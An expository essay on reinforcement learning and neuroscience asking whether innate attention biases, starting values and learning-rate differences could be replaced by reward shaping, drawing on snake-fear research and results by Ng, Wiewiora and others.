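# Whether attention biases and developmental timing reduce to reward shaping in principle

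## What the question asks and what a learner is made of

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an animal or computer program learns what to do from a running score called reward. Behaviour that leads to reward becomes more common, and behaviour that leads to punishment (negative reward) becomes rarer. An animal's genes determine much of what it finds rewarding, so food and warmth feel good before it has learned what they are for. Genes also influence what an animal comes to like, fear or pursue by shaping the connections its brain starts with, what catches its attention, and the ages at which it learns most easily. Engineers often guide an artificial learner by giving it extra rewards, a technique called reward shaping. The question is whether, for each of the other inborn influences, some choice of reward could in principle have had the same effect on the same learner.

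### Two explanations of a fear of snakes

*Itsy Bitsy Spider…* (Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues, 2017) cites surveys in which more than a third of children and of adults report a strong dislike of spiders and snakes. One explanation is that the sight of a snake is punishing from birth, so an infant who sees one receives a small negative reward and learns to avoid whatever leads to the sight. The other explanation is that snake-like shapes draw attention but are otherwise neutral. When a parent screams or something hurts, the infant is more likely to have been looking at the snake than at the grass beside it, and so learns to fear the snake. Either process can produce an adult who avoids snakes.

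Both explanations appeared in an online exchange about where human values come from. Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), argued that genes cannot attach feelings directly to abstract concepts such as death or cheating, because these concepts form during life, at unpredictable locations in a cortex whose connections probably start out random. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) supports this with the case of people blind from birth, whose brains develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to a fixed location for the concept of a person would miss it in them. Turner accepted that there could be an innate detector, wired to the neurons that carry signals out of the eye, that releases reward in response to a cute face. Beyond that, he expected the genome to work through fairly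 simple means, such as the architecture of the learning system and the settings that govern learning in each region.

In a comment on the essay, Kaj Sotala responded to the passage about sensory detectors. He wrote that evolutionary psychologists used to propose a hardwired fear of snakes and spiders, while more recent research places the bias in the sensory system, which gives such shapes extra attention and so makes fear more likely to become associated with them. This extends Turner's argument more than it contradicts it. Both have in mind a simple detector close to the eye, but its output goes to the reward system in Turner's example and to attention in Sotala's. The general question, in this small case, is whether that difference in wiring affects what the animal ends up valuing.

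Elsewhere in the discussion, a critic of Turner's essay pointed out that circuits for danger and bodily need are older than the cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce, which would give genes indirect influence over learned concepts. Turner agreed that the essay should have addressed this, but asked for evidence that the influence extended to abstract concepts. He raised his probability that genes have access to several interesting mental events from 4% to 8%, then lowered it to 3%.

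*Attention to snakes not fear of snakes* (Sotala, 2020) took its idea about snakes from *Sinking In*, a review by the psychologists Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020). The review criticized Seligman's older theory of preparedness, which holds that people have special mechanisms for learning ancestral fears. If the theory is right, people given mild shocks while looking at snakes should learn fear faster than people shocked while looking at flowers, lose it more slowly, and keep it even when told that no more shocks will come. The review found that experiments had rarely shown faster learning, that instructions did change the fear, and that most of the positive results on slow loss came from a single laboratory. Three years earlier, Hoehl and colleagues had cited the same kind of experiment as considerable evidence for preparedness, though they added that adults may have learned their associations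 from other people.

Infants have had less time to learn, and the evidence for early attention in them is fairly good. *Superior detection of threat-relevant stimuli in infancy* reports that babies of 8 to 14 months respond faster to snakes than to flowers. Overt fear seems to come later. In *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* (2021), infants of 7 to 15 months showed no sign of fear when they handled jars with snake-skin patterns. In work that Rutgers University reported, three-year-olds who feared snakes were no quicker at spotting them than those who did not, as one would expect if the attention bias does not depend on the fear.

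The nearest thing to evidence for inborn aversion is a measurement of infants' pupils. Hoehl and colleagues showed six-month-olds pictures matched for colour, brightness and size. Pupils widened by 0.14 mm on average for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. Pupil size did not differ between snakes and fish when the same 16 infants saw both, but in a second experiment, where 32 infants each saw only one kind of animal, pupils widened by 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish. In a commentary on the paper, Denzer (2018) disputed the inference from wide pupils to fear. That caution seems right, since pupils also widen with focused attention. Hoehl and colleagues also note that arousal strengthens memory, so a third possibility is that an aroused infant learns more from each frightening event without finding the snake unpleasant to begin with.

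Early attention seems better established than early aversion, though the evidence does not rule out the aversion.

Even if the attention explanation is true of infants, we still wouldn't know whether a different reward would have produced the same fear in an infant with no attention bias. That question is about learners in general, and answering it requires an account of how a learner works.

### One step of learning

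*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary in full. A state is the situation the learner is in, and an action is something it can do there. The reward function assigns a number to what happens. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards usually count for less, so the learner multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

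A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. Q-learning, one of the simplest learning methods, revises that estimate after every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest Q-value among the actions b available in s′. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the learner received and now expects, minus what it had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

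A young monkey in the state "snake on the path" has two actions, going on and turning back. Both have a Q-value of 0, and α is 0.1. The monkey goes on and gets a fright, which gives a reward of −1. The episode ends there, so the update has no future term. The prediction error is −1, and the Q-value of going on falls to −0.1. A second fright produces an error of −0.9 and a Q-value of −0.19, and further frights bring it closer to −1. Turning back still has a Q-value of 0, so a monkey that always chose the action with the higher value would never go on again and would learn nothing more about snakes. Many artificial learners therefore take a random action now and then.

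An animal's reward signal, r, arises inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, therefore call it misleading to think of an animal's reward as an object in the world, like a piece of fruit. So nothing in the definition of reward confines it to facts about the outside world.

### What genes can change besides reward

The update has several other parts, and genes can affect learning through any of them:

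- Starting connections give the learner estimates or detectors before it has any experience. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual structure, picks out motion, faces and threats before the cortex has learned what a face is, as Adam Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, describes.
- Innate responses supply an action that the animal never had to learn. Rats that expect nausea make a disgusted face and rats that expect pain freeze, whatever cue led them to expect it.
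- Attention affects which parts of a scene the learner takes in, as with infants who turn quickly towards snakes.
- Associability is the rate at which a particular cue gains or loses strength for a given prediction error. Heyes and colleagues describe fruit flies that, after 40 generations of selection, learned about colours but not flavours, or the reverse, depending on which had reliably predicted bitter quinine.
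- Plasticity windows are periods of life in which part of the learner can change more than it can later. A newly hatched chick will adopt almost any large moving thing as its parent, including a human, but only early on.
- Architecture determines which signals can reach which parts of the brain and which situations the learner can tell apart. The learning centre of a fly's brain has separate compartments, which receive signals from about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron.

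In practice, it can be hard to tell a change in attention from a change in the ability to form associations. Heyes and colleagues point out that the flies may have evolved greater attention to colour rather than a greater ability to associate colour with quinine, and the breeding experiment is consistent with both explanations.

### The formal question

Let L be a learner with one of these biases and R its reward function. Removing the bias while keeping everything else the same, including the update rule and the environment, gives the baseline learner, L₀. The question is whether there is a reward function R′ such that L₀ learning from R′ matches L learning from R. Since genes have to fix R′ before the animal meets its particular surroundings, it also matters whether a single R′ has to work in every environment or each environment may have its own.

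Most of the biases are easy to remove, given some reasonable conventions about what a learner without them looks like. Its starting estimates can all be zero or close to it; Singh and colleagues used random values between −0.001 and 0.001. A learner without an attention bias gives equal weight to everything in view, one without special associabilities has a single learning rate for all cues, and one without plasticity windows keeps that rate for life.

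Architecture has no such neutral setting. Suppose a monkey's visual system groups all snakes together, so that a fright from one lowers the monkey's estimate for the rest. Removing the grouping might leave the monkey with a separate estimate for every image it could see. But that is also an architecture, and an odd one, since the monkey would learn nothing about the next snake from the last. The baseline might instead group snakes with sticks. A reward that makes up for one of these changes may be useless for the other, so any answer about architecture depends on the baseline chosen.

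### What it means to match

"Matches" can mean at least four things, each more specific than the one before:

1. Same optimal policy: the best possible way to behave is the same under R′ as under R.
2. Same final behaviour in the training environment: once learning has settled, the two learners choose each action with the same probability in the world where they learned.
3. Same updates throughout learning: given the same experience, the two learners change their estimates by the same amount at every step.
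4. Same behaviour in new situations as well: the match extends to situations that neither learner has met.

The optimal policy depends on the reward and the environment, not on how the learner learns. So if a bias affects only the course of learning, keeping the old reward is enough to match the optimal policy. This is a very weak kind of match, because the baseline learner might take a thousand times as long to find that policy, or never find it.

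The monkey example shows that two learners can match in final behaviour but not in their updates. Suppose the biased monkey learns about snakes at a rate of 0.2 and the baseline monkey at 0.1. With the same fright of −1, the biased monkey's estimate goes to −0.2, −0.36 and −0.488, and the baseline's to −0.1, −0.19 and −0.271. After enough encounters, both end up close to −1 and behave alike without any change to the reward, but their updates differ from the first fright. Doubling the baseline monkey's punishment to −2 makes the first updates match, since its estimate now also drops to −0.2. But its next value is −0.38 where the biased monkey has −0.36, and its estimate is now heading for −2. This change can also make their final behaviour differ. If fruit worth 1.5 lies just beyond the snake, the biased monkey will eventually learn to go on and the baseline monkey will learn to turn back.

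New situations are harder still. Two learners can make identical changes in every state they visit and still respond differently to a snake of an unfamiliar colour, because their responses depend on their starting estimates and on how each one generalises from one sight to another.

### What the reward may depend on

The answer also depends on what information R′ may use. Murphy notes that most of the literature lets the reward depend only on the current state and action, or on those and the next state. If R′ may also depend on the learner's age, the same event can be rewarding in youth and neutral later. One participant in the discussion of Turner's essay suggested that sexual desire works largely this way, through reward circuits that change over time, possibly with some help from innate attention biases.

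A still broader class of rewards can depend on the whole history. Murphy gives the example of the video game Minecraft, where a single frame may not show whether a player has sheared a sheep to get wool, so the reward has to depend on several recent frames. But we can always redefine the state to include a clock or a record of the past, which turns a reward that depends on age or history into one that depends on the state. Any restriction on the reward therefore means little until we specify what the state contains.

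The most permissive rule lets the reward depend on the learner's own current estimates. Singh and colleagues leave room for this, since they define reward over the agent's state and let the contents of that state depend on the agent's architecture and learning algorithm. Marblestone gives the example of young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note they sing matches an older tutor's song. The bird had to learn that song first, so its reward circuits must use something learned. But a remembered song is not an estimate of future reward (a Q-value), so the example does not show a reward that depends on such estimates.

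A reward of this last kind threatens to make the reduction trivial. To make the baseline monkey copy the biased one exactly, we can calculate the punishment that produces the right change at each fright. The punishments are −2, then −1.8, then −1.64, and in general −2 − Q, where Q is the monkey's current estimate. Solving the update equation for r in this way can produce any change in a single Q-value, as long as the learner updates that value at all. But the reward function then contains a description of the bias it was meant to replace, so the claim that everything reduces to reward tells us little about the bias.

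If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, and must produce the same updates throughout, the claim is false. The monkey is a counterexample because it needs three different punishments for the same action in the same state, and a function of state and action can give only one. The informative cases lie between these extremes, where the reward has limited access to the learner and the match has to be close enough to matter.

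### Who has a stake in the answer

Singh and colleagues treat reward as a product of evolution. Their framework starts with an agent A, a range of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness for any life history. The optimal reward function for A is the one that gives the highest expected fitness across those environments. It depends on A and need not resemble fitness. They expect good rewards to reflect both regularities in the environments and structural peculiarities of the agent, and they later tested this idea in simulations. If a reward can make up for a peculiarity of the learner, then much of what looks like innate structure could have been innate reward instead.

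Marblestone approaches the question from neuroscience. Of the three ingredients of modern AI he lists (architectures, learning rules and training signals), he considers training signals "deeply underexplored" and thinks they are where we have most left to learn from the brain. He builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex and a few other large structures, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which Marblestone takes as a sign that evolution put much of its detail there. That would fit a brain with many specialised rewards. But in his account the steering subsystem also contains reflexes and directs attention to faces and voices, so we can't infer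 from the cell types alone how much of that detail is reward.

Heyes and colleagues argue that evolution has mostly changed what goes into learning and what comes out of it, and has left the central mechanisms largely unchanged. If an attention bias and an innate punishment can lead to the same fear by the same steps, a psychologist could not tell from even a complete record of what people fear which of the two evolution used. To find out, the psychologist would have to measure attention and aversion directly, early in life.

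## When innate starting values equal a shaping reward

Starting estimates have the clearest relation to reward of all the inborn influences. Suppose a monkey is born with a low estimate of any situation that contains a snake. A monkey that starts from zero instead will learn in exactly the same way, update by update, if it is given a fairly simple extra reward. The proof comes from work on artificial learners, where engineers wanted extra rewards that would speed up learning without changing which behaviour was best.

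### Extra rewards that cancel out

Extra rewards often go wrong, for example when an agent can collect them repeatedly without pursuing its goal. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of a program that has to ride a bicycle to a distant goal and gets a bonus for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles and keep collecting the bonus. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent, rewarded for touching the ball, that might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

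Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that agents cannot exploit in this way. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the learner moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of much higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs something.

To see why this is safe, follow a learner through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Its first step earns an extra γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀). Its second step earns γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁), which counts for γ times as much because it comes one step later, so it contributes γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁). The two γΦ(x₁) terms cancel. The same thing happens at every later step, and after T steps all that remains is

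γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The other term depends only on where the learner started, which it didn't choose. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online course notes, adds that the result also covers nearly best policies, since each falls short of the best by as much as before. The notes trace the idea to a similar theorem that Porteus published in 1975.

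The optimal policies match in every environment with these states. A genome would need only the potentials and the learner's discount factor to build F. But F must depend on the next state as well as the current one. A version that depends only on the current state and action can replace Φ(s′) with its average over the states that might follow, but that average differs between environments, so genes could not fix it in advance.

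### Why other extra rewards are less safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form will change the optimal policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a proof that relies on environments with no other reward, where every policy is equally good before the reward is added.

Suppose turning left earned a higher extra reward than turning right, even when both led from the same state to the same place. In a world where both always lead there, turning right would no longer be optimal, so the extra reward would have changed the set of best policies. An extra reward that never changes that set therefore cannot depend on the action once the start and end states are known. Similarly, if one endless path from a state earned a higher total extra reward than another, only the path with the higher total could be optimal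 in a world where the learner could choose between them. So all endless paths from a given state must earn the same total extra reward.

We can therefore recover the potential. Let Φ(s) be minus the total extra reward from s, which is the same along every path. The total from s is the extra reward F(s, s′) for the step to s′ plus γ times the total from s′, so −Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the formula above.

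The converse depends on how many environments the reward has to be safe in. Ng and colleagues assumed complete ignorance, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues showed that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that whenever two different states can follow the current one, different actions could lead to them. This covers a learner that knows it is on a grid and cannot jump across it, but does not know where the walls are.

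In a single known environment, many other extra rewards are harmless. For example, a bonus for an action that is already the best leaves it the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Genes fix an animal's rewards before it is born, so those rewards have to suit more than one environment, but only the range its ancestors tended to meet. An extra reward that is harmless across that range need not have Ng and colleagues' form.

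### The same updates from a different start

Matching the optimal policy is easy because the learning process doesn't have to match. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a much stronger result. He compared two Q-learners with the same learning rate and discount factor. The shaped learner starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives the extra reward F. The head-start learner starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and never receives F. Given the same experiences, the two change their Q-values by the same amount at every step.

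The proof is by induction. Before any experience, neither learner has changed. Suppose their changes have been equal up to some point, so that the head-start learner's Q-values are still higher by exactly Φ(s) for every action in every state. Both learners now take action a in state s, receive r and arrive in s′. If Q stands for the shaped learner's values, its prediction error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

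and the head-start learner's is

r + γ max [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, we can take it outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both learners multiply the error by the same learning rate, so their Q-values still differ by Φ(s) after the update. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from prediction errors.

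A short corridor makes this concrete. It has two states, s1 and s2, followed by a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the potentials are 0.5 for s1, 0.8 for s2 and 0 for the goal. The extra reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 for the step from s1 to s2, and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for the step to the goal. The shaped learner starts with Q-values of 0 for going forward, and the head-start learner with 0.5 and 0.8. Walking the corridor twice gives these results:

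| Step | Prediction error, both learners | New Q-value, shaped learner | New Q-value, head-start learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2, first walk | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| s2 to goal, first walk | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| s1 to s2, second walk | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| s2 to goal, second walk | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The learners differ by 0.5 in s1 and 0.8 in s2 throughout.

Equal updates do not guarantee equal behaviour, because the learners' Q-values differ. Wiewiora's second theorem guarantees equal behaviour for learners whose choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. These include learners that always take the action with the highest value, learners that usually do so but sometimes act at random, and learners that use the softmax rule, which raises an action's probability smoothly with its value. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state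 doesn't change their choices. It would change the choices of an animal that chose actions in proportion to their values. With values of 1 and 3, the animal would take the better action 75% of the time, but adding 4 to both values would reduce that to 58%.

When the second theorem applies, the two learners have the same chance of taking each action next, and therefore the same chance of every sequence of experiences. Their actual experiences may still differ by luck, but no observer could tell from behaviour alone which learner had the innate starting values and which had the shaping reward.

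A number attached to a state can affect the choice between actions by changing the prediction errors that follow them. Suppose either learner can also stay in s1. The first time it does, it gets a prediction error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, compared with 0.22 for the first step forward. After trying each action once, it prefers to go forward, even though it has never reached the goal. With no potential and starting values of zero, both errors would have been zero. In the same way, the first time a monkey with a low starting value for snakes takes a path that brings one into view, its estimate of that path's value falls, although nothing bad has happened. A preference between actions that exists before any trial is a different kind of bias, because it requires a potential that depends on the action as well as the state.

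So under these conditions, a shaping reward can replace innate starting values at every update, and the reward does not depend on the learner's current estimates. Replacing a difference in learning rate, however, required a punishment that changed with the monkey's Q-value.

Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount factor out of F. Suppose the goal in the corridor is worth only 0.5, and the learner in s2 can either go to it or stay in s2 forever. Going is better because staying earns nothing. With the correct extra reward, going is worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, while staying yields −0.08 at every step, for a total of −0.8, so going is still better. Without the discount factor, going is still worth −0.3 but staying is worth 0, so the learner should never leave. An innate reward of this kind would therefore have to be tuned to how steeply the animal discounts the future.

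### What happens when an episode ends

The telescoping sum left a term γᵀΦ(x_T) that vanishes only if the steps go on indefinitely, which they don't in many tasks. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The learner should then prefer the first whenever γ is above about 0.1, which it nearly always is.

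Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward for the final step, but the same problem can then arise one step earlier. The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends because time has run out, so that the last step cancels the extra reward the learner has accumulated. A state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

Wiewiora's equivalence needs the same correction. No actions follow the goal, so it has no Q-values for a head start to raise. If the goal in the corridor had a potential of 1, the shaped learner's first error on reaching it would be 1 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.1, while the head-start learner's would still be 0.2. For an animal, the problem would arise if an innate reward made it worthwhile to finish in a particular place, whatever happened there. The leftover term shrinks with each step between a choice and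 the ending, so it would mostly affect choices made shortly before the ending.

### Potentials, starting values and constant rewards

An animal could have both innate starting values and an extra reward, and their effects would add together. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave learners on a 25-by-25 grid what should be the best possible potential, the true value of each state. The extra reward then brings the total for a correct move to exactly zero, and the total for a wrong move is lower. Yet learners whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps. Learners that started at 0 found one quickly, but their performance took much longer to stabilize.

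Wiewiora's theorem explains the failures. Each of these learners is equivalent to an unshaped one whose starting values are the true values plus 1, minus 1 or unchanged. If everything starts too high, each action turns out worse than its starting value, so the learner has to try them all, possibly many times. If everything starts too low, the first action it tries may look good by comparison, and it keeps repeating that one. On the first update, an action's value rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting value. So even perfect innate knowledge of which states are good can be nearly useless if the starting values are all too high or too low.

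Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except final ones. In further grid experiments, where the potential reflected the distance to the goal and the only reward came at the goal, learners found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched their starting values. When each step instead gave a reward of −1, the results were more mixed even with the right constant. Some learners got stuck returning to a place where time had previously run out, because the strongly negative potentials made any ending highly rewarding.

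Adding a constant to all potentials adds a constant to all rewards. If every state has the same potential Φ, the shaping reward is F = (γ − 1)Φ at every step. With γ at 0.9, a punishment of 0.1 at every step has the same effect as raising all starting values by 1. An animal with a slight, constant discomfort would explore like an animal born expecting things to be good, because both would value what they have tried a little less than what they haven't.

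Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) used this idea to improve exploration in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, subtracting a constant from every reward helped a Q-learner find the goal and worked better than a standard bonus for rarely visited states. Adding a constant instead made learners cautious about untried actions, which helps when they must learn from a fixed set of records and cannot test their guesses.

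Müller and Kudenko rightly object that Sun and colleagues overlooked final states, which can matter a good deal. Suppose a learner can end the episode at once for no reward or take ten steps and receive 0.5 on the last. With γ at 0.9, the longer route is worth about 0.19, so it is the better choice. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward at every step makes the longer route worth about −0.46 and ending at once worth −0.1. The subtraction was meant to make the learner optimistic, but here it makes ending at once the better choice.

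### Learners that generalise

Wiewiora's proof, as Murphy also notes, is for the tabular case used so far, in which the learner keeps a separate Q-value for every state and action. An animal cannot store a separate number for every view of every snake. A simple alternative is to describe each state and action by a list of features, learn one weight per feature, and compute the Q-value as the weighted sum of the features.

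Innate starting values must then come from starting weights. If some set of weights produces exactly Φ(s) in every state, whatever the action, the equivalence still holds. Adding those weights to the head-start learner's starting weights makes the prediction errors equal, by the same argument as before. Each error changes the weights in proportion to the features, which are the same for both learners, so the weight changes are equal too.

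Often no convenient weights produce the desired starting values. In *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014) wanted a program that played Atari video games to start with the same optimistic estimate for every screen. The program described each screen with 28,672 features, each recording whether a certain colour appeared in a certain tile. Because the number of active features varied, giving every weight the same starting value would have made some screens look better than others. Doubling the number of features would have fixed this, but they instead left the weights at zero and subtracted 1 − γ from every reward, after rescaling rewards by the size of the first one the program received. To stop the program from ending games early, they added a final penalty in place of the small penalties it would have received if the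 game had run to its maximum length.

The results were what one would expect from an optimistic start. The program learned faster in *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road and random moves rarely get it across. It took longer to learn which situations were bad in *Private Eye*, where mistakes lose points.

There are also cases where no starting weights can replace the shaping reward. Suppose s1 and s2 in the corridor look the same to the learner, so they share one weight for going forward and one for staying, and no starting weights can give the two states different values. If both weights start at c, going from s1 to s2 and staying in s1 produce the same error, −0.1c, so the learner learns nothing about which way to go. But if a separate innate circuit can tell the states apart and delivers the extra reward, the errors from a start of zero are 0.22 for going forward and −0.05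 for staying, as before. The reward gives the learner information that starting weights cannot, unless they favour one action from the outset. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help a learner with a limited view of its state, but left the analysis for later work.

The extra reward also makes the true values of going forward harder to approximate with one shared weight. Without it, they are 0.9 in s1 and 1 in s2, which one weight can fit fairly well. With it, they are 0.4 and 0.2, which are twice as far apart. The theorem of Ng and colleagues guarantees that the best policy in the environment stays the same, but not that a learner that can't represent each value separately will settle on the same behaviour with the extra reward as without it.

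Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of adjustable weights, raise a further problem. In a weighted sum, the features determine how much an error changes each weight, but in a deep network the change also depends on the other weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v. With an input of 1, the settings u = 1, v = 1 and u = 2, v = 0.5 both give an estimate of 1. If the true value is 0, the error is −1 in both cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, the standard update lowers u by 0.1 × v and v by 0.1 × u. The new estimate is 0.81 for the first setting and 0.585 for the second.

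The two networks had the same estimates at birth but different ones after a single update. A potential can describe only the starting estimates, so no potential reproduces this difference. In a larger network, the starting weights also affect which other situations' estimates change with an update. For example, two monkeys might value all snakes equally at birth, yet only one might become wary of green snakes after a brown snake frightens them both.

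The equivalence still holds in a deep network if the innate value comes from a separate part that never changes and is added to the learned part to give the animal's estimate. The innate part then adds Φ(s) to every estimate without affecting how errors change the learned part, so it has the same effect as an extra reward F. A hardwired circuit beneath a flexible cortex might work roughly like this. The equivalence also holds for a constant reward shift if the network's last layer adds an adjustable constant to its output, because the starting value of that constant doesn't affect how errors change the other weights. Sun and colleagues' argument for deep networks is only approximate, but their conclusion is exactly right in this second case, leaving final states aside.

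If the innate value is built into the flexible weights, it may not last until the animal needs it. In a table, the starting value for a state stays the same until the learner visits that state, but in a network, learning about other states can change it earlier. Müller and Kudenko give this as their reason for not matching the potential to the network's starting values when they tested deep networks on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car out of a valley. A monkey with such a network might lose much of its innate wariness before it met its first snake, whereas an extra reward would still apply at that first encounter, however late it came.

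### How long a head start lasts

With enough practice in the corridor, the head-start learner's values approach 0.9 and 1, the true values, which it would have reached from any other start. The shaped learner's values approach 0.4 and 0.2. According to *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), shaping lowers the optimal Q-values in each state by Φ(s), so the ranking of actions is unaffected. The shaped learner receives the extra reward throughout its life, but it eventually behaves the same way it would without that reward.

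So an innate starting value influences an animal's early choices without giving it a lasting aim. Suppose a monkey starts with an estimate of −1 for going on past a snake, its learning rate is 0.1, and every snake it meets is harmless. Each time it goes on, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward zero, and after 22 encounters less than a tenth of the original wariness is left. If the sight of a snake were itself punishing, with a reward of −1 each time, the estimate would stay at −1 for life. No choice of starting values could produce that, because this kind of punishment changes which path is best, while a shaping potential never does.

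The head start fades only if the animal keeps getting evidence. A monkey that always turns back gets none, so its starting estimate may last as long as a real aversion would. Starting values can also determine whether a learner finds a distant goal at all. Wiewiora cites results showing that if a learner's values start too low, the number of steps it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they start high and the world is deterministic, the number grows only polynomially. For an animal with a short life, this difference could matter more than what it would eventually have learned.

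A lifelong fear of snakes is therefore weak evidence for an innate punishment. A better test would be whether the fear survives many harmless encounters that the animal cannot avoid.

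## Innate responses and looking preferences

Rewards change behaviour only through learning, so a reward can affect only later choices. Two infants who differ only in what they find rewarding will therefore act with the same probabilities until something rewards one more than the other. If an infant turns towards the first face it ever sees because of how its brain is wired, no change of reward could have made an infant without that wiring do the same the first time it saw a face.

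Learners that plan are an exception. Suppose an infant predicts that turning left will reveal a face and turning right a blank wall. If its reward function assigns 1 to the predicted face and 0 to the predicted wall, it will turn left before it has received any reward. This requires a model of what its movements will reveal, either inborn or learned from other sights, and a reward function that responds to imagined sights as well as real ones. Since the baseline learner keeps the rest of the original learner's design, this exception applies only if the original could plan too.

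### Advice about particular actions

A potential attached to a state cannot favour one action from the start. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on the action as well, a method called potential-based advice. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), which adapts the method to learners that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, gives the motive: a function of states alone may not capture all the information a teacher could pass on. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, set out the version that is easiest to compare with a head start. If the learner takes action a in s and then action a′ in s′, its extra reward is

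F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Suppose a shaped learner starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and a head-start learner starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s, a). Both use Sarsa, which uses the value of the next action taken where Q-learning uses the maximum value over actions. The potentials enter both learners' prediction errors in the same way, so, given the same experience, the two learners change their estimates by the same amount at every step, as in Wiewiora's theorem about starting values.

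When we add up the extra rewards, the terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s, a) for the first state and action. The learner chose that action, though not the state, so the extra reward now affects which choice is best.

Suppose an infant can look at a face, which is worth 0.6, or at a toy, which is worth 0.4, and the episode ends after one look. The advice is 0.5 for the face and 0 for the toy. Nothing follows the look, so the extra reward is −0.5 for the face and 0 for the toy. The head-start infant begins with estimates of 0.5 and 0, looks at the face first, and learns the true values with enough practice at both. The shaped infant, which receives the extra reward, begins with estimates of 0 and 0 and so has no initial preference. Its estimates settle at 0.1 and 0.4, so it ends up choosing the toy, even though each look at the face produces the same prediction error in both infants. The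 extra reward that corresponds to an inborn inclination to look at faces therefore penalizes looking at them.

We can fix this by adding the potential back whenever the learner chooses, so that it takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). The shaped infant then compares 0.6 with 0.4 and behaves like the other infant from its first look. But a number that favours one action at the moment of choice, before any learning, is an innate response. We have moved the bias from the starting estimates into the choice rule without turning it into reward.

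Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to avoid the correction. They wanted an expert to be able to reward any action without changing the best policy. Ordinary advice can fail at this. If the expert gives the same action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the potentials cancel (ignoring discounting) and the learner receives no extra reward for going from one to the other. In their method, the learner also learns a second set of estimates, trained on the negative of the intended reward, and uses these changing estimates as the potential. Once the estimates settle, the extra reward equals the intended one on average.

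They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start, where the advice was to move right or down. Learners given this advice as a plain bonus found loops that let them collect the bonus repeatedly, and they got worse at reaching the goal over 100 episodes. Learners given the same advice in potential form learned faster than those given no advice.

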